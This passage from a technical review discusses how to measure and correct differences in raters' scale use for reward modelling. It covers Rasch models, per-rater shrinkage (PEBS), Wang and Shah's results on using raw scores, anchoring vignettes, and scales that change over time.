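Many-facet Rasch models save on unknowns by giving each rater only one number, their severity. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, applied such a model to 50,070 social media comments. Their 11,143 annotators answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it was insulting or called for violence. The model compares the probabilities of neighbouring answers $k$ and $k-1$:

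$$\log \frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

Here $\theta_n$ is how hateful comment $n$ is, $\delta_i$ is how much hatefulness question $i$ requires, $\alpha_j$ is the severity of rater $j$, and $\tau_k$ is the threshold for answer $k$. A more severe rater is less likely to choose the more hateful of the two answers. If the other three terms add up to 1, a rater with a severity of 0 chooses that answer 73 per cent of the time, and a rater with a severity of 1 chooses it half the time.

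The model needs a chain of shared comments that connects all the raters. If two groups of raters had no comments in common, adding 1 to every $\theta_n$ and $\alpha_j$ in one group would not change any prediction, so nobody could tell whether its raters were stricter or its comments were more hateful. Kennedy and colleagues therefore gave each rater 6 comments from a common reference set and 20 others, and had four raters review each comment outside the reference set. The reference comments covered the whole range from supportive to genocidal, so no rater saw only a narrow part of it. With 260 answers per rater, the severity estimates had a reliability of 94 per cent.

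Kennedy and colleagues then trained language models to predict the comments' scores. Their best model used the rater's severity as an extra input, predicted the answers to the ten questions, and converted those answers into a score. Its average error was 0.849, against 0.861 for a model that predicted the score directly. Both were meant to predict scores that the Rasch model had already corrected for severity, so the comparison doesn't show how much the correction helped.

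A single severity estimate per rater can also be too simple. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) fitted a separate Rasch model to the posts about each of eight social groups, which gave each participant eight estimates of their tendency to see hate speech, one per group. A rater can then be strict about insults to one group and lenient about insults to another, a difference that looks more like an opinion than a way of using the scale.

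Rasch measurement treats poor fit as information about the raters or the questions, not as a reason to change the model. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) used Rasch measurement to examine how nine language models answered the same hate speech questions. On the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the thresholds were out of order. Suppose a question has three answers, with the first threshold at 1 and the second at −1. For a comment at 0, halfway between them, the Rasch model gives each outer answer a probability of 42 per cent and the middle one only 16 per cent. The middle answer isn't the most likely for any comment. The language models still agreed well about violence, with an alpha of 0.76, so agreement alone doesn't show that every step on a scale is useful.

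The same check could show that a rater who chose ten classes distinguishes only five. But these models use the same thresholds $\tau_k$ for all raters, so a self-made scale would need its own set of thresholds. The table compares what the methods require.

| Method | Unknowns per rater | Ratings per rater | Shared items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardising | Average and standard deviation | Dozens | None, if raters see similar sets |
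| Offset and slope | Two | At least two, usually many more | Yes, or predictions from a shared reward model |
| Thresholds | One fewer than the number of classes | Several near each threshold | Yes, or predictions from a shared reward model |
| Many-facet Rasch | One severity | Fewer than for a slope or thresholds | A chain that connects all raters |

### Borrowing from the other raters

When a rater has given few ratings, the developer can combine that rater's own estimate with the average for everyone. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, does this with offsets and slopes. PEBS stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, and it works in the following steps:

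1. Train one reward model on everyone's preferences.
2. For each rater, fit a line that predicts their ratings from the reward model's scores.
3. Estimate how much slopes really vary between raters. This is the variance of the fitted slopes minus the part that sampling error explains, or zero if the result is negative.
4. Average the slopes, giving more weight to the precise ones.
5. Move each rater's slope towards that average, and do the same with the offsets.

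The last step uses the formula

$$\hat b_i = \omega_i\, b_i + (1 - \omega_i)\, \bar b, \qquad \omega_i = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_i}$$

where $b_i$ is the rater's own fitted slope, $\bar b$ is the average slope, $\tau^2$ is the variance between raters and $V_i$ is the sampling variance of this rater's slope. Suppose the variance between raters is 4 and the sampling variance is 12. The weight is then 4/16, or 0.25. If the rater's own slope is 9 and the average is 5, the result is 0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 5 = 6. Three times as many similar ratings would reduce the sampling variance to 4, raise the weight to 0.5 and move the result to 7.

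Raj tested the method on PRISM, using data from 1,394 people who had each scored at least six answers on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows the typical error in predicting scores that were not used to fit the lines.

| How the reward model's score becomes a predicted rating | Error, in points |
|---|---|
| No correction | 27.13 |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
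| Separate lines, moved towards the average | 23.33 |

PEBS reduced the error by 8.6 per cent compared with using one line for everyone. Correcting only each person's offset reduced it by 7.5 per cent. This correction helped even when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores so that they carried no information. The main benefit therefore comes from knowing how high each person's ratings usually are, which doesn't show whether that person is generous or liked the answers more.

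PRISM participants rated answers in their own conversations, so PEBS uses the reward model's scores in place of shared items. If the reward model underrates answers on a topic that one participant often asks about, PEBS will treat that participant as generous. When Raj tested predictions on whole conversations that had not been used to fit the lines, the gain fell to 5.9 per cent. A rival method that groups people into learned types achieved a gain of 8.1 per cent on that test.

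With five or more ratings per person, PEBS did better than a single line fitted to everyone. With about three, it did worse. Separate lines without shrinkage needed 20 ratings per person to match the single line. PEBS improved predictions for 72 per cent of people and worsened them for 28 per cent. It shifts estimates furthest towards the average for people with few ratings, so if those people mostly belong to an underrepresented group, the correction can erase what is distinctive about that group's scales.

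The gain was similar, at 9.7 per cent, on PluriHarms, where 100 people rated harm from 0 to 100. On MultiPref, a dataset of five-step preferences, it was only 0.5 per cent, compared with the 18 per cent predicted by Raj's formula. Raj attributes this to the method's assumption of bell-shaped variation, which ratings with few steps violate. Self-made scales may have the same problem, since Kharyal's participants used six or seven classes on average.

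### Failures on some base models

Raj also tried PEBS on HelpSteer2. Because this dataset doesn't identify its annotators, Raj treated the five qualities they rated, such as coherence and verbosity, as if they were five raters. The table shows how much the correction reduced the error on coherence ratings when the reward model was trained to predict coherence and when it was trained to predict verbosity.

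| Base model | Trained on coherence | Trained on verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium-14B | 42% | 43% |
| Mistral-Small-22B | 20% | 42% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | −110% | 43% |
| Llama-3-8B | −171% | 43% |

A reduction of −171 per cent means that the error nearly tripled. In both failures, the reward model's predictions were unusually close together. The correction may have gone wrong because it is hard to fit a reliable slope to scores that barely vary, but Raj treats the link as an observation, not a proven cause. The failures are also weak evidence about human raters. On PRISM and PluriHarms, the method reduced the error with all three base models Raj tried, including a small Llama model.

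### Why the correction can't change the order

PEBS uses a straight line for each person to convert the finished reward model's scores into predicted ratings. If the slope is positive, a higher score becomes a higher predicted rating. With an offset of 50 and a slope of 6, for example, scores of 2 and 1 become 62 and 56. Tests that count how often a reward model puts the better of two answers first therefore can't show any improvement, and accuracy on PRISM was 68.3 per cent with either a common line or personal ones. A negative slope would reverse the order, but only one of the 1,394 people had one, and it was close to zero.

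The correction changes the gaps between answers. It lowered the average Bradley-Terry penalty by 5.7 per cent, but the typical pair hardly changed, and most of the gain came from a minority of raters with unusual offsets.

Raj also ran a small test of training a language model on the rewards. With uncorrected rewards, performance collapsed once training had moved the model a KL divergence of 1.0 from its starting point. With corrected rewards, it did not collapse. Raj reports a "judge-reward gap" of +2.16, with a confidence interval that excludes zero. But if the correction applies the same line to all answers, it only changes the strength of the reward relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting point. A comparison with uncorrected rewards rescaled to the same spread would show whether the improvement came from knowing each rater's scale.

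In another experiment, Raj used the corrected rewards to relabel preference pairs and trained new models on the new labels. Accuracy on people left out of training rose by 8.8 percentage points with one language model and 12.9 with another. But for two answers judged by the same person, the uncorrected rewards would almost always have produced the same labels, so the gain may have come more from the relabelling than from the correction.

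Correcting the ratings before training the reward model can change how model versions rank. If strict raters judged one version and lenient raters judged another, removing the raters' offsets changes what the reward model learns about the two versions.

### Scales of any shape

All these methods assume something about the shape of the response function. Wang and Shah proved that even without such an assumption, more than the order of each person's ratings is useful, contrary to what many researchers had believed.

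The starting case has two items and two reviewers, each of whom scores one item, assigned at random. Each reviewer's response function, which turns an item's quality into a score, can have any shape as long as a better item gets a higher number. An adversary may choose these functions to make it as hard as possible to tell which item is better. Because neither reviewer scores both items, a method that uses only each reviewer's rankings can do no better than guessing at random.

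Picking the item with the higher score doesn't always help. If one reviewer scores from 0 to 1 and the other from 1 to 2, the second reviewer's item always wins, and it is the better item only half the time. Wang and Shah prove that no fixed rule can beat the coin for every possible pair of response functions. A partly random rule can. It picks the item with the higher score with probability

$$\frac{1 + w(d)}{2}$$

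where $d$ is the gap between the scores and $w$ rises with the gap, for example $w(d) = d/(1+d)$.

Suppose two items have qualities of 0.8 and 0.3. One reviewer reports the quality, and the other, who is lenient, adds 1. If the lenient reviewer gets the better item, the scores are 1.8 and 0.3, and the rule picks the better item with a probability of 80 per cent. If the lenient reviewer gets the worse item, that item has the higher score, 1.3 to 0.8, but the gap is smaller, so the rule still picks the better item 33 per cent of the time. The average is 57 per cent, which is better than a coin flip. The rule does better because the lenient reviewer's score exceeds the other score by more when the lenient reviewer has the better item, whatever the shapes of the two reviewers' scoring functions.

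The rule's advantage over a coin toss can be tiny. If the lenient reviewer adds 100 instead of 1, the rule is right 50.002 per cent of the time. The rule also wastes information when the reviewers share a scale, because picking the higher score would then always be right. In Wang and Shah's simulation, one version of the rule made about 25 per cent fewer errors than a coin toss when the reviewers shared a scale, and 9 per cent fewer when one reviewer added 1.

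Wang and Shah extend the result to many reviewers and to longer rankings. The extension to rankings is the closest to reward modelling, since each reviewer scores two items and the method can use both the order and the sizes of the scores. This method always beats the best method that uses only the order, provided all true rankings are equally likely beforehand. This gives developers a reason to keep the raw scores even when they train on rankings. It doesn't justify pooling the scores, because they also prove that comparing average scores can't guarantee better results than a coin toss, however many reviewers there are.

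### Separating scale from opinion

A flexible response function still can't show whether Dana uses larger numbers than Eli or cares more about the clips. To separate the two, both must rate items that they see in the same way. Survey researchers do this with anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary people. Suppose two respondents both rate their own life satisfaction 60, but one rates the life satisfaction of the person in a vignette 40 and the other rates it 70. If they picture that person in the same way, the first respondent is more satisfied than that person and the second is less satisfied.

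The method, which Gary King and colleagues proposed in 2004, assumes that people use the same scale for the vignette as for themselves and that they all understand the vignette in the same way. The economist Angus Deaton doubted the second assumption, because people may be unable to imagine a life very different from their own. They may also fill in missing details from their own lives.

Benjamin and colleagues therefore added questions that are less open to interpretation, such as how dark a circle is or how curvy a line is. They asked 3,358 people nine of these visual questions and nine vignettes, all on a scale from 0 to 100, and estimated an offset and a slope for each person relative to the average respondent. The offsets had a standard deviation of 7.9 points, and 95 per cent of the slopes lay between 0.4 and 1.6. Where the average person reports a difference of 10 points, someone with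 a slope of 0.4 would report 4 points and someone with a slope of 1.6 would report 16.

Even 18 questions were too few to measure one person's scale well. The fitted slopes had a standard deviation of 0.38 and a typical standard error of 0.27, so about half of their variance was noise. Benjamin and colleagues therefore use the slopes to correct averages and correlations but advise against correcting individual answers. This is partly because dividing by a slope mistakenly estimated as close to zero produces enormous errors. A developer correcting single ratings has the same problem and could reduce it with shrinkage, as PEBS does.

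To check the corrections, the researchers compared people's heights in feet and inches with their ratings of how tall they were. After correction, the standardised relationship rose from 0.49 to 0.85 for height and from 0.40 to 0.91 for weight, where 1 would be ideal. The researchers also removed random error from the spread of the ratings, which accounts for part of the rise, so these figures overstate how much correcting for scale helped.

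Only about three fifths of the differences in scale use were common to all kinds of question, which makes it hard to choose calibration items for a reward model. Raters are likely to see a grey circle in the same way, but a rater may use numbers differently for circles than for answers. Sample answers are closer to the real task, but raters may disagree about how good they are. Using both would give some evidence about why Dana's ratings of clips range so widely. If her ratings of grey circles also range widely, the cause is probably her scale. If only her clip ratings do, she may care more about clips or have a separate habit for rating them.

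### Scales that vary with time

Developers need to re-estimate a rater's scale if it keeps changing. About 2,500 of Benjamin's respondents answered the calibration questions again, typically seven weeks later. About 89 per cent of the variance in slopes persisted, but only 55 per cent of the variance in offsets did. If raters of clips behave similarly, a developer could measure slopes occasionally but would have to check offsets much more often.

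Koren and Bell's *Advances in Collaborative Filtering* cites changes over time as a prime example of information that makes recommendations more accurate, and Koren's Netflix model gave each customer a separate leniency for each day. These models are used only to predict the next rating, which doesn't require separating a change of scale from a change of taste. The developer of a reward model has to separate them, and therefore has to include repeated items.

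Suppose a rater gave four clips ratings of 2, 4, 6 and 8 in January and gives the same clips 2, 3, 4 and 5 in March. If the rater's opinion of the clips hasn't changed, each March rating is 1 plus half the January rating. A new clip that gets a 4.5 in March would have got a 7 in January. Without noise, two repeated clips of different quality would have been enough to find this linear relationship.

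Letting every threshold change freely in every session would require far too many ratings. A rater with seven classes and ten sessions would have 60 thresholds, and perhaps only 100 ratings from which to estimate them. The developer can instead assume that scales usually change slowly, and apply the shrinkage formula with last week's estimate in place of the average rater's. Suppose last week's offset was 2, week-to-week changes in offsets typically have a variance of 0.25, and the estimate from this week's repeated items is 3, with a sampling variance of 0.75. If last week's estimate was accurate, this week's estimate gets a weight of 0.25, and the combined estimate is 2.25.

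An extension changes a scale suddenly, so the developer needs to record when it happens. Before a rater adds −1 to a scale that starts at 0, a 0 means "0 or worse", because the rater had no lower number to give. A threshold model can treat the early zeros this way and keep all the old thresholds. Otherwise, R4 would learn a false difference between equally poor clips rated before and after the extension. The same applies to the top number before a rater adds a higher one.

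The developer can test whether the old thresholds stayed in place by having the rater score some clips again. If a clip moves from 0 to −1, the new threshold alone can explain it. But if several clips move from 0 to 1, the rater has probably respaced the scale, and the developer should estimate new thresholds from that point on.

The studies above don't test this on self-made scales. Raj, Kennedy and Benjamin all used ratings on scales fixed by a designer, and Netflix customers rated on a five-star scale. Kharyal and colleagues let people extend their scales but trained on the order of the classes, without estimating response functions. A direct test would record the time of every rating and extension and have raters judge some clips both before and after extending their scales. It could then compare fixed and time-varying thresholds by how well each predicts held-out ratings and how well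 agents trained on the resulting reward models perform.
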